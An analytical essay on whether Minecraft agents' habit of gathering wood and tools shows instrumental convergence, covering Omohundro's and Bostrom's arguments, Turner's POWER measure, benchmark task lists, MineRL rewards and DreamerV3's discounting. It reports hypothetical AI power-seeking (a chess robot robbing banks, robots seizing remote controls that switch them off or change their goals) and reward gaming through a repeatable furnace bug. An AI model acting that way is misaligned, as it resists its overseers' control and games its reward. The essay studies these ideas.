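# Resource gathering and tool progression in Minecraft agents as convergent subgoals

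## Minecraft's crafting economy and the idea of a convergent subgoal

Minecraft is a video game about gathering blocks and building things out of them. AI researchers also use it to test agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it. Agents that play the game very often begin by collecting wood, then make tools, then dig for stone and ore. Writers on AI often cite this behavior as an example of a convergent subgoal, an intermediate aim that helps to achieve many different final goals, because wood and tools help with so many of the things a player might want. Some philosophers and computer scientists expect advanced AI systems to gather resources for the same reason, whatever purpose their designers gave them. It is hard to tell from watching Minecraft agents play whether they gather for that reason, in large part because of the game's rules.

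### The game and its rules

Mojang Studios released Minecraft in full in 2011 and has sold more than 425 million copies, a record for a video game. The world consists of cubes of materials such as dirt, stone, wood and ore. Players break blocks, carry them in an inventory with a limited number of slots, and place them elsewhere. The software generates the terrain of each new world from a random number, so players cannot know in advance where the trees or ore will be. Players can kill a dragon or complete a list of achievements, but both are optional, and many other activities, such as building, are equally valid ways to play. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which assembled thousands of Minecraft tasks for AI agents, treats this openness as an advantage. It points out that the game, unlike most others, defines no reward to maximize and has "no fixed storyline to follow".

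How much a player needs to gather depends on the mode. In survival mode a player starts with nothing and must gather or craft every item. Attacks, falls and drowning drain a health bar, and a hunger bar runs down until the player eats. Monsters appear in the dark, and a full day and night lasts only twenty minutes, so a new player soon has a use for walls and torches. In creative mode the player can fly, almost nothing does any harm, and a menu supplies unlimited amounts of every item, so the player has no reason to chop down a tree for wood.

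Survival players craft items by combining materials according to fixed recipes. Most recipes need a crafting table, which is made of wood. *Block of the Week*, a column on the game's official website, credits the crafting table with making "almost all other blocks possible". The furnace smelts ore into metal and cooks food. According to the column's entry on the furnace, everyone knows how a first day goes: "Punch a tree, collect a bunch of wood", make a crafting table and basic tools, dig a mine, and build a furnace from the stone.

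Minecraft's tech tree is the order in which items unlock one another, from logs to wooden, stone, iron and diamond tools. A player can break a log with bare hands but needs a pickaxe to collect stone or ore, and *Taking Inventory*, a column on the official site, notes that the pickaxe is often the first tool people make. Any pickaxe will collect stone and coal. Iron ore requires a stone pickaxe or better, while gold, redstone, emerald and diamond ore require an iron one, according to the list of ores on Fandom, a host of player-written wikis. Fandom's pickaxe page explains that a player who breaks gold ore with too weak a tool gets no ore. Diamond tools therefore come late. PC Gamer's *Everything you need to know about diamonds in Minecraft* advises getting an iron pickaxe before looking for diamonds, and making one requires a furnace, a stone pickaxe, a wooden pickaxe and logs.

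Tools also wear out. A wooden pickaxe lasts for 60 blocks, a stone one for 132, an iron one for 251 and a diamond one for 1,562. A player who keeps digging therefore has to gather some material just to keep a working pickaxe.

A lucky player can skip several steps in the chain, because chests in mineshafts and villages sometimes hold an iron pickaxe and some villagers sell pickaxes for emeralds. Copper tools, a recent addition, are not required for the next stage. In *Pickaxe Progression Rebalance*, a post on the game's feedback site, a player asks why anyone should craft them, then, and proposes stopping stone pickaxes from mining iron so that everyone has to make a copper one first.

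The tech tree came about much as that proposal describes. In a test version from January 2010, every player began with one of each tool. Two weeks later the developers replaced this kit with stocked chests. They made pickaxes craftable on 29 January, required better pickaxes for mining harder materials from 1 February, and added the furnace on 19 February. Within about six weeks, nearly every player needed wood to get a pickaxe, which nobody had needed at the start. The need for wood is a design decision, and any claim about what agents do in Minecraft has to allow for that.

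A player who loses all health drops everything in the inventory and reappears at a fixed spawn point. The dropped items vanish after five minutes unless the player retrieves them. Whoever runs the game can switch this penalty off, or choose a "hardcore" mode in which death permanently ends play in that world. Under the ordinary rules, a player who carries a large stock of material risks losing it, so accumulating material has a downside even where it is plentiful.

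### Final goals, subgoals and convergence

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake or, for a program, the objective its designers or users have set. A subgoal is an aim the agent pursues on the way to that goal. Behavior is instrumental if the agent does it because it leads to the goal and would stop if it no longer did. Someone who collects planks to build a boat, and stops on finding a boat already there, was collecting instrumentally. If they keep collecting anyway, they have a standing tendency to acquire, which means they gather whether or not their current goal calls for it.

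In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves, to protect themselves from harm and to acquire resources. In his March 2008 conference talk, he named the resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and argued that having more of them helps with almost any goal. His recurring example is a machine that only plays chess. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the chess robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting both, and its harmless goal of playing chess ends up motivating it to rob banks.

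Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the resource argument to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better chess, then you should try to get more resources. The argument depends on both having the goal and resources being useful for it. Both conditions hold in Minecraft when the goal is to build a wooden house. When the goal is to find a cave, the second may well fail, because a player can often walk to a cave empty-handed. Omohundro himself notes that the argument does not apply to some "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off.

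In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue such values, he argues. His examples include resource acquisition, self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement and better technology. A Minecraft pickaxe fits two of these categories because it is both a resource and a piece of technology.

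Bostrom also objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner pull of the kind people feel. He gives the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent aim in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with many other goals. Yet nobody would normally speak of a drive to file taxes. The article on instrumental convergence at Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes a similar point with air travel. Everyone on an airplane has a ticket, but it would be a mistake to conclude that passengers have an independent urge to buy tickets and will take any they come across, when they bought them to get somewhere.

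Arbital's article also contains a semi-formal definition. Let $U$ be a utility function, that is, a rule that scores outcomes, and let $\Pi$ be the set of policies open to the agent, where a policy is a complete way of choosing actions. An efficient agent picks the policy with the highest expected score:

$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

A class $X$ of policies, such as all those that collect at least one log, is instrumentally convergent if $\pi^*$ falls inside $X$ for the great majority of simple, computable utility functions. Arbital sets the threshold at 90 percent and notes that the figure is arbitrary. $U$ does not have to mention logs, and the agent needs no separate preference for wood. If some policy outside $X$ scores higher, the agent will not collect any logs.

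On this definition, $X$ has to beat the available alternatives, not just doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveler to San Francisco, for example, but so would a $400 one. Arbital therefore treats "acquire resources" as a much safer candidate for convergence than a narrow method of acquiring them, and gives mining with pickaxes as an example of a narrow method. In the real world, a better method than a pickaxe is usually available. Minecraft's designers ruled out most of the alternatives, so this narrow strategy looks far more universal in the game than it would elsewhere.

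Whether an agent has reason to gather more also depends on how much effort gathering takes. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count repeatedly, provided that nothing else had a higher expected value and acquiring them had no relevant downside. But agents that can't acquire resources easily may often find that more material is not worth the effort. A Minecraft player is in that position for much of the game, since each extra log takes time, fills inventory space and may mean being outdoors after dark. So the thesis does not predict that an efficient agent will hoard, and for a small goal it may predict that the agent stops after gathering three logs.

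These claims rest on argument rather than observation. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Omohundro and Bostrom's case intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". Others dispute it, including Gallow, whose *Instrumental Convergence?* tests the thesis with decision theory. Part of Minecraft's appeal is that researchers can observe what agents do in it.

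### Three kinds of agent

Reinforcement learners improve by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Minecraft has no built-in reward, so researchers must write one. Most reinforcement learners also multiply future reward by a discount factor, a number below 1, for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away for less than a hundredth of one percent. Getting a first diamond takes thousands of steps, so researchers often add milestone rewards for intermediate items, such as the first log or a furnace. DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known Minecraft agent of this type.

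Imitators learn from human players. In behavioral cloning, the basic method, researchers train a policy to predict the players' actions and then let it act on its predictions. OpenAI's VPT started out this way. Fan and colleagues gathered more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, about 33 years of footage, and trained a model to score how well a short clip matches a written phrase such as "shear sheep to obtain wool". They used the score as the reward for a reinforcement learner rather than cloning the players. An agent can thus be both an imitator and a reinforcement learner, and human habits could enter this one through its reward.

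Language models learn about Minecraft from their training data, which includes a large part of the internet's text. This knowledge can be quite specific. When Fan and colleagues asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 that had never played the game, how to bring a pig into the Nether, the game's underworld, it returned four steps that began with finding a pig and putting a lead on it. To play, a language model receives a written description of the situation and a goal, and answers with a command or a short program. Software then carries this out in the game, often through Mineflayer, a JavaScript library with commands such as walk, dig and craft. In Voyager, an agent of this kind from 2023, a language model also proposes the tasks.

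### Two claims about the same tree

Anyone can check that wood is useful for most goals in Minecraft by reading the recipes, without running an agent. That an agent gathers wood because it is useful for its goal is a further claim, which can be tested by observing the agent. If the claim is true, the agent should stop gathering wood when its goal changes to one for which wood is useless, or when it learns that the recipes have changed so that wood no longer helps. Bostrom's thesis contains both claims, and infers that agents will pursue a thing from the fact that it is useful. Wood is useful in Minecraft almost by construction, but showing that agents pursue it for that reason requires evidence about particular agents.

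A reinforcement learner may chop trees because doing so led to reward during training, without computing anything about wood as it chops. Arbital's article allows that reinforcement and repetition can produce much the same behavior as foresight. The habit formed because chopping trees was instrumentally useful, but whether the agent still chops them as a means to an end depends on what it does when its goal changes and it gets no further training.

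An agent that walks up to a tree on its first morning may be doing so for any of these reasons:

- Reward. Its trainers paid for logs, or for something that requires logs, and training strengthened whatever earned the payment.
- Imitation. Human players punch trees first, and the agent reproduces the opening moves in its data, including for goals that the humans in the recordings never had.
- The wording of the prompt. An instruction to "make progress", or a few sample tasks about mining, comes close to ordering the gathering outright.
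- Recalled game knowledge. A language model has read countless guides that begin with wood and repeats their advice.
- Planning from the goal. The agent works backward from what it is after, finds that it needs wood, and collects as much as the plan requires.

Omohundro and Bostrom describe only the last of these, though a reward-trained habit that tracks the goal closely enough would be hard to distinguish from it. Recall and planning also overlap, because a planner may rely on recalled recipes. A language model that recalls how to make a boat and infers that it needs planks is planning with recalled facts, whereas one that recalls "start by getting wood" and does so when asked to find a cave is following a routine.

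## How many goals in the game depend on wood and tools

How useful a log or a pickaxe is depends on the recipes, the goals a player might have and what the player already holds. The recipes are fixed, but changing the goals or the starting inventory can make these items much more or less useful.

### The cost of a first diamond

Getting a diamond from an empty inventory is a standard test for Minecraft agents, and the best of them now pass it. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li et al., 2026) reports that its agent succeeded in every run when it used OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra.

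The test takes little material. One log makes four planks, and two planks make four sticks. *Crafting Table Recipe* lists four planks for a crafting table. Every basic pickaxe takes three units of its material and two sticks, according to Tynker's *Minecraft Pickaxe*. A furnace takes eight cobblestone, which a player collects by breaking stone with a pickaxe. These recipes are for version 1.21 of Java Edition, the original PC game. MC Toolbox's *Crafting Table*, a recipe browser, uses the same recipes for that version and for version 26.2, from 2026.

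| Item | Recipe | Planks | Cobblestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 4 planks | 4 | 0 |
| Sticks, two batches of 4 | 2 planks per batch | 4 | 0 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | 3 | 0 |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | 0 | 3 |
| Furnace | 8 cobblestone | 0 | 8 |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 11 | 11 |

The three pickaxes need six sticks, but sticks come in fours, so the player makes eight and has two left over. Three logs give 12 planks, one more than the total. The player must also smelt three iron ore, each of which yields one ingot according to Fandom's *Iron ore*. According to Fandom's fuel table, a plank smelts one and a half items, so smelting three ingots takes two planks. A player who burns only planks therefore needs a fourth log. Three logs are enough if the player burns the spare plank, a spare stick and the old wooden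 pickaxe, which together smelt exactly three items. Coal also removes the need for a fourth log, since one lump smelts eight items.

The total is therefore three or four logs, 11 cobblestone and three iron ore, which gives a baseline for judging how much agents collect. If an agent has chopped 40 logs by the time it reaches its first diamond, at least 36 of them are excess acquisition, meaning material beyond the minimum its goal requires. Some excess may be prudent, because players die and lose what they carry, but an agent needs a reason of that kind to collect far more than four logs.

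The recipes also form a dependency graph, with an arrow from each item to whatever it unlocks. The route to a diamond looks like this:

logs → planks → crafting table and sticks → wooden pickaxe → cobblestone → stone pickaxe and furnace → iron → iron pickaxe → diamond

Everything on the route depends on logs, but much less depends on diamonds. Players can use them to craft diamond tools and armor. A diamond pickaxe can also collect obsidian, one of the few blocks that weaker pickaxes can't collect, according to BreezeWiki, a copy of the players' wiki.

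### Measuring convergence as a share of goals

An item's position in the graph can be turned into a number. Define the convergence of an item as the share of goals that become reachable or cheaper once the agent holds it:

$$C(x) = \Pr_{g \sim D}\big[\,c(g \mid s + x) < c(g \mid s)\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is a distribution over goals, $s$ is the agent's starting situation, and $s + x$ is the same situation with one unit of item $x$ added. The least playing time the agent needs to reach goal $g$ is $c$, which is infinite if the agent can't reach the goal.

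The table lists ten invented goals, all equally likely, for a survival player who starts with nothing and crafts every tool. For each goal, it shows whether one log, one iron pickaxe or one diamond would save the player time.

| Goal | Log | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a boat | yes | no | no |
| Build a wooden cabin | yes | no | no |
| Build a 20-block cobblestone tower | yes | yes | no |
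| Make a furnace | yes | yes | no |
| Make an iron bucket | yes | yes | no |
| Get a diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| Make a diamond pickaxe | yes | yes | yes |
| Find a cave | no | no | no |
| Find the ocean | no | no | no |
| Dig a small hole in dirt | no | no | no |

The log has a convergence of 70 percent, the iron pickaxe 50 percent and the diamond 20 percent.

Replacing two of the ten goals, the boat and the cabin, reverses the order of the iron pickaxe and the log. The new goals are to knock one block of stone out of a wall and to open a cave mouth closed by one block of stone. *Pickaxe Tiers in Minecraft (1.21.5)* (2025) notes that players can break stone without a pickaxe, although it takes much longer and the stone drops nothing. An iron pickaxe saves time on both new goals. One log doesn't, because a wooden pickaxe and the table to make it on take nine planks, or three logs, and punching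 through one block is quicker than fetching two more logs if the nearest trees are some way off. The iron pickaxe now scores 70 percent and the log 50 percent.

The reversal depends on goals that a player can reach without any tool. Any goal that requires something only a pickaxe can collect also requires the wood for a pickaxe. If a list contains only such goals and things to craft from wood, the iron pickaxe cannot rank above the log for a player who starts empty-handed. The log's score still depends on how many goals on the list need no tool, such as finding a cave. A list of only those goals would give all three items a score of zero.

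The starting inventory also matters. If the player begins the original ten goals with an iron pickaxe, a second pickaxe helps with none of them, because the first lasts long enough for any one goal. The share of goals that need a log drops to 50 percent, because the tower and the first diamond no longer require wood.

| Goals and starting inventory | Log | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
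| Original ten, empty-handed | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Two stone-breaking goals replace boat and cabin, empty-handed | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| Original ten, iron pickaxe in hand | 50% | 0% | 20% |

How much wood a player already has makes a similar difference. Of the seven original goals that call for wood, only the cabin takes more than four logs, so a player's first log helps with 70 percent of the goals and the fifth with 10 percent. On this list, wood is therefore a convergent subgoal mostly for the first few logs.

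*Toy model*, a blog post on convergent instrumental goals, also varies the goal within a fixed world, but uses reasoning rather than simulation. It describes robots that push boxes while weaker agents look on. One robot earns a reward for every box that reaches a target square, another wants the opposite, a third wants just one box there, and a fourth wants to keep the weaker agents safe. The world also contains winged shoes that make their wearer faster and remote controls that can switch robots off or change their goals. With one robot at a time, the post finds only mild support for convergence and calls the results "very situational". When all four robots share the world, they have much more reason to seize the remote controls. The post concludes that convergence is generally stronger in richer environments. Minecraft is rich by that standard, but many goals in it still require no tools.

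### POWER

The share of goals an item helps with counts a saving of ten seconds the same as a saving of an hour. A log saves a little time on each of seven goals, while a diamond completes one of its two goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general measure that accounts for the size of the benefit.

They model the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states in which the agent's actions determine the probabilities of what comes next. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state and represents a goal. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most discounted reward that any policy can expect to collect from state $s$ under that goal, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The POWER of a state is then

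$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The formula averages over reward functions drawn from $D$ and assumes that the agent plays perfectly for each one. It subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. We can apply the measure to an item by comparing the POWER of a player who holds it with that of the same player without it.

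Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, since the agent gets whatever reward is there. If the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there for good, POWER rises to 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random draws. With $n$ such choices it is $n/(n+1)$. Going from one choice to two adds about 0.17, while going from nine to ten adds less than 0.01, so here too extra options are worth less to an agent that already has many.

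Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is "sensitive to choice of distribution". If $D$ puts all the reward on a dead-end state, that dead end has the most POWER possible. Their main results therefore concern most distributions rather than all of them. If one state's options include a relabeled copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions. This roughly describes a player with an iron pickaxe compared with a player without one, because the first player can drop the pickaxe and have nearly the same options as the second, or keep it and have new ones.

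This describes a player who already has the pickaxe. Making one takes time, which is wasted if the player only wants to find a cave. The theory also covers only optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave learned policies to future work. Philosophers dispute how much we can learn about the goals agents will actually have from an average over possible goals.

Independent random rewards are also an odd model of what Minecraft players want. Most states of a Minecraft world differ only in details such as which block of dirt is missing, and nobody sets such details as goals. A list of goals that people have set is a more natural distribution.

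### MineDojo's tasks as a sample of goals

The MineDojo collection contains 3,142 tasks. MineDojo's *Benchmarking Suite* calls 1,581 of them programmatic, meaning that software can check from the game state whether the agent has succeeded. It gives the following counts.

| Category | Tasks | Goal | Starting equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 895 | Obtain an item | Varies, sometimes the right tool |
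| Tech tree | 213 | Craft and use a tool, armor or device | Nothing, or tools of a given level |
| Combat | 471 | Defeat a creature | Mostly weapons and armor, wooden to diamond |
| Survival | 2 | Stay alive | Nothing in one, a sword and food in the other |
| Creative | 1,560 | Build, find or do something | Not classified |
| Playthrough | 1 | Kill the Ender dragon | Nothing |

Harvest and tech tree tasks, which all have an item as the goal, make up 1,108 of the 1,581 programmatic tasks, or 70 percent. They make up 35 percent of the whole collection, which also includes many creative tasks.

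It is hard to say how many creative tasks require gathering materials. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 of the tasks by hand, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and had GPT-3 generate the other 302. Many are building projects, such as a football stadium or a haunted house. Others, such as finding the ocean or digging a hole, need no materials. One task is to build a replica of the Eiffel Tower out of iron blocks. MineDojo's step-by-step advice for it, also written by GPT-3, starts with choosing a site and goes straight on to building. It has no step for mining the iron, so it suits a player who already has the blocks, as any player in creative mode does. The share of tasks with material goals would stay at about 35 percent if no creative task required gathering, and would be 85 percent if all of them and the dragon fight did. Nobody appears to have sorted the creative tasks in a way that would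 narrow this range.

The dependence on wood is easier to count among the harvest targets. The general item lists in MineDojo's source code contain 48 natural items, 30 that a player can craft by hand, 47 that need a crafting table and 15 that need a furnace. Making a crafting table requires wood, and making a furnace requires a crafting table and stone. A player who starts with nothing and has to make these items needs wood for at least 62 of the 140, or 44 percent, just to get the workstation. Some hand-crafted items, such as planks, sticks and torches, also need wood, so the full share is higher. These figures count items rather than tasks, and one item can appear in several tasks with different starting equipment.

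Most of MineDojo's tech tree tasks give the agent tools at the start. The source code lists separate targets for agents that start with bare hands and for those that start with wooden, stone, iron or golden tools. These lists give exactly the published total of 213 tasks if the 15 archery, explosives and redstone items (redstone is the game's version of electrical wiring) appear once for each of those five starting levels and once more for diamond tools. By that count, 52 tasks start with bare hands and 161 with tools, so about three quarters of the tasks designed to test progress through the tech tree let the agent skip part of it.

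### Why benchmarks favor items

Item goals are common in benchmarks partly because software can check them easily by reading an inventory. It is harder for software to judge whether an agent has built a convincing haunted house. *You Live More Than Once* (2026), which tests a language-model agent in MineDojo, uses only harvest and tech tree tasks and explains that success "can be measured from the final inventory" or from whether the agent used the item. That choice raises the share of item goals from 35 percent to 100 percent.

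*MCU* (2023) offers a much wider choice, with 3,452 short tasks that include combat, building, trading and animal care. It also tried to exclude impossible tasks, such as mining a diamond with a wooden pickaxe. But the 70 tasks that *MineEvolve* (2026) drew from it to test long-range planning all came from the tech tree, in groups named for wood, stone, gold, iron, redstone, diamond and armor. Agents normally start these tasks with an empty inventory, and by the ordinary recipes every group depends on logs. The choice of tasks therefore makes getting logs a convergent subgoal for all 70, regardless of how agents play.

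Benchmarks differ in how much they favor item goals. *MineLand* (2024), a simulator for large groups of agents, lists 6,053 tasks, including 1,361 harvest tasks and 861 tech tree tasks. These two item-focused categories make up 37 percent of all tasks and about half of the survival, harvest, tech tree and combat tasks. Combat alone has 2,232 tasks, slightly more than harvest and tech tree combined.

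All these lists reflect what their designers wanted to test and could score, so they are poor evidence of what players want in general. An agent that gathers wood on nearly every task in one of these benchmarks may just be doing what the tasks require. Its wood gathering would be more informative if half of the goals on the list required no materials.

### When the agent already has the tool

MineDojo's task templates also show how quickly better tools stop adding to what an agent can do. One list in its source code has six things to mine: cobblestone, coal, iron ore, gold ore, redstone and diamond. Another has five pickaxes to mine them with. Under the game's rules, a wooden or golden pickaxe can collect two of the six, a stone one three, and an iron one all six. A diamond pickaxe can collect the same six, and its main advantages over an iron one are that it digs faster and lasts about six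 times as long.

Similarly, supplying a tool can remove the reason to gather wood without changing the goal. MineDojo has four versions of its wool-harvesting task, with or without shears in the inventory and with or without a sheep nearby. According to its documentation, the agent in the hardest version has to craft shears and find a sheep. Shears are made of iron, so crafting them requires most of the steps for making an iron pickaxe, starting with gathering wood. In the easiest version, the agent can walk up to the sheep and shear it, so it doesn't need any wood.

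Agents need more wood as their tools wear out, but not much. One log makes eight sticks, enough for the handles of four iron pickaxes, which together can mine 1,004 blocks.

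## Agents rewarded for each step of the tech tree

The reinforcement learner DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without any recordings of human play. Its trainers rewarded it for its first log and for ten more items between the log and the diamond, so the fact that it starts with wood, like a human player, doesn't by itself show that it discovered a convergent subgoal. How much of its gathering is instrumental depends on which items earned a reward, how often they earned it, and how far ahead a reward could influence what the agent learned.

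### The MineRL Diamond reward

DreamerV3's list of rewarded items comes from MineRL, a set of Minecraft environments for training agents. MineRL was also the basis of a competition, run each year from 2019 to 2021, to train an agent that could get a diamond. MineRL's *General Information* gives the points for each item:

| Item | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
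| Sticks | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

An agent earns the points for an item only the first time it gets one in an episode, a single attempt that starts in a new world with an empty inventory. In the 2021 competition, an episode ended when the agent got a diamond, died or reached 18,000 steps (15 minutes at 20 steps per second). According to *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022), the organizers made the points rise steeply so that an agent that came close to a diamond would beat one that reliably got the early items. They wanted to prevent specification gaming, which means scoring well without doing what the designers intended.

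Paying only once per item also discourages gaming the reward. MineRL has a "dense" version of the same task that pays every time the agent obtains a listed item. There, 64 cobblestone, which fit in one inventory slot, earn as much as a diamond. *Repeated reward for logs and furnace*, a post on the competition's forum, reports a bug that had a similar effect in the ordinary version. The agent received 32 points whenever its number of furnaces went from zero to one, so it could put its furnace down, break it and collect it again for another 32. Doing this 32 times would match the reward for a diamond. Another MineRL environment, Treechop, gives the agent an iron axe and pays one point per log, up to 64. An agent trained on Treechop or the dense version could easily learn to collect far more than it needs, and the reward would be enough to explain why.

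The competition results suggest that hand-designed rewards can help considerably. In the research track, which banned them, the winning team averaged about 77 of the 1,571 points. In a second track that allowed any method, the winning team wrote a more elaborate reward system to help its agent explore which items depend on which, and the agent got a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes. The team also simplified the controls to 20 useful actions, so the rewards were not the only reason for the difference.

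### How DreamerV3 learns

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) kept MineRL's twelve items, from logs to diamonds, but made each worth one point so that the total would be easy to interpret. The agent also gains 0.01 points for each heart of health it recovers and loses 0.01 for each heart it loses. Episodes end when the player dies or after 36,000 steps (30 minutes).

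The agent sees a small image of the scene, its health and hunger, and the number of each item it holds. It also receives the largest number of each item it has held so far in the episode, which shows the milestones it has reached. Crafting takes a single action instead of mouse movements through a menu, and blocks break faster than in the normal game.

DreamerV3 consists of three neural networks that train at the same time:

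- The world model compresses each observation into a short code. Given an action, it predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues.
- The critic estimates how much discounted reward will follow from a given state.
- The actor chooses the actions. Training makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the critic expected.

The actor and critic learn mainly from sequences that the world model generates, which Hafner and colleagues describe as imagining the future. These sequences are only about 15 steps long, or less than a second of play. None of them covers the whole route from a tree to a diamond, so only the critic's estimate accounts for later rewards. During play, DreamerV3's actor picks each action directly from the current state, without looking ahead. This is closer to a trained habit than to working backward from a goal, although the habit can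 depend on what is in the inventory.

The world model could still contain much knowledge about crafting that doesn't come from the rewards. In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on learning to predict rewards. A network trained this way can learn that logs turn into planks whether or not making planks is rewarded. What the agent tries to make still depends on the rewards.

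Hafner and colleagues trained ten copies of the agent from different random seeds, for 100 million steps each. By the end, the agents averaged 9.1 points per episode, or about nine of the twelve items. Three established reinforcement learning algorithms, IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO, averaged 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1 points. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training, and none of the others did. But even at the end of training, DreamerV3 got a diamond in only 0.4 percent of episodes. The diamond therefore contributed about 0.004 of the 9.1 points, and the earlier items contributed the rest.

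*Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, in 2025. It adds "to our knowledge" to the claim that DreamerV3 was the first to collect diamonds without human data or a curriculum. On the project page, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report that the agent collected its first diamond after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play. Until then it had never received the diamond reward, so whatever it had learned about gathering came from the rewards for the other eleven items and the small rewards for health.

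### How much a distant diamond is worth

Even after an agent has found a diamond, discounting leaves the diamond reward with almost no influence on how the agent treats trees. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997 per step, so its horizon, commonly measured as $1/(1-\gamma)$, is 333 steps, or about 17 seconds. A reward that far away keeps 37 percent of its value.

A diamond is much further away than that. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, which introduces the successor Dreamer 4, report that experienced players take 20 minutes on average to get one, or 24,000 actions. At that distance the reward keeps this fraction of its value:

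$$0.997^{24000} = e^{24000\,\ln 0.997} \approx e^{-72.1} \approx 5 \times 10^{-32}$$

| Delay | Steps | Share of the reward that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 94% |
| 10 seconds | 200 | 55% |
| 1 minute | 1,200 | 2.7% |
| 5 minutes | 6,000 | 0.0000015% |
| 20 minutes | 24,000 | 0.000000000000000000000000000005% |

DreamerV3 may need fewer steps than a person, since it crafts instantly and breaks blocks faster. But even if it needed only five minutes to get a diamond, the diamond would be worth less than a ten-millionth of a point at the start. A diamond more than about 77 seconds away is worth less to the agent than avoiding the immediate loss of one heart.

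A better critic would not help, because the discounted total it estimates is itself tiny. No reasonable increase in the reward would help either. For a diamond 24,000 steps away to be worth one point at the start, its reward would have to be about $2 \times 10^{31}$ points, compared with 1,024 in MineRL's original table. A discount factor of about 0.99997 would preserve half the reward over that distance, but DreamerV3 uses 0.997 for every task.

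The first log, by contrast, earns a full point immediately. It can also be made into four planks, and two of those into sticks, so two more actions can earn two more points. The first log is therefore worth about three points to the agent, and the prospect of a diamond adds practically nothing. For a person who chops down a tree to get a diamond, the log is a subgoal, but in the agent's training the first log was a goal in its own right. DreamerV3 would have learned to get a log even if diamonds had earned no reward.

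An agent rewarded for each step can still reach a diamond, because once it learns to get one item, it can discover the next by exploring from there. It only has to find a diamond from the point where it already has an iron pickaxe, and it never has to take diamonds into account when gathering wood.

Rewarding only the wooden pickaxe would be a fairer test of whether an agent can learn to gather wood for a later purpose than rewarding only the diamond, because the three logs a pickaxe takes are much closer to the reward. With the same discount factor, a diamond-only agent would probably fail, but the failure would be hard to interpret. The agent would first have to find a diamond by chance, which took 30 million steps even with eleven rewards along the way, and the reward would then be too heavily discounted to teach it anything about wood. When Hafner and colleagues removed parts of DreamerV3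 in their experiments, they changed the algorithm but kept the same list of rewarded items.

### Gathering that earns nothing by itself

DreamerV3, however, gets no reward for much of its gathering. It earns a point for the first log, the first cobblestone and the first iron ore, but nothing for later ones. With the ordinary recipes, making an iron pickaxe from as few materials as possible takes three or four logs, 11 cobblestone and three iron ore. Of these 17 or 18 units, 14 or 15 earn nothing. Hafner and colleagues note that the agent has to learn to collect some items several times to reach the next milestone.

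The scores show that it does learn this. Unless it found supplies by luck, an agent that took only one log would stop at three points, because it could make planks and then either sticks or a crafting table, but not both. An agent that took plenty of wood but only one cobblestone would stop at six, because a stone pickaxe takes three cobblestone and iron ore requires a stone pickaxe. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1, so it must often have collected cobblestone that earns nothing directly. Even PPO, which averaged 5.1, must often have taken several logs.

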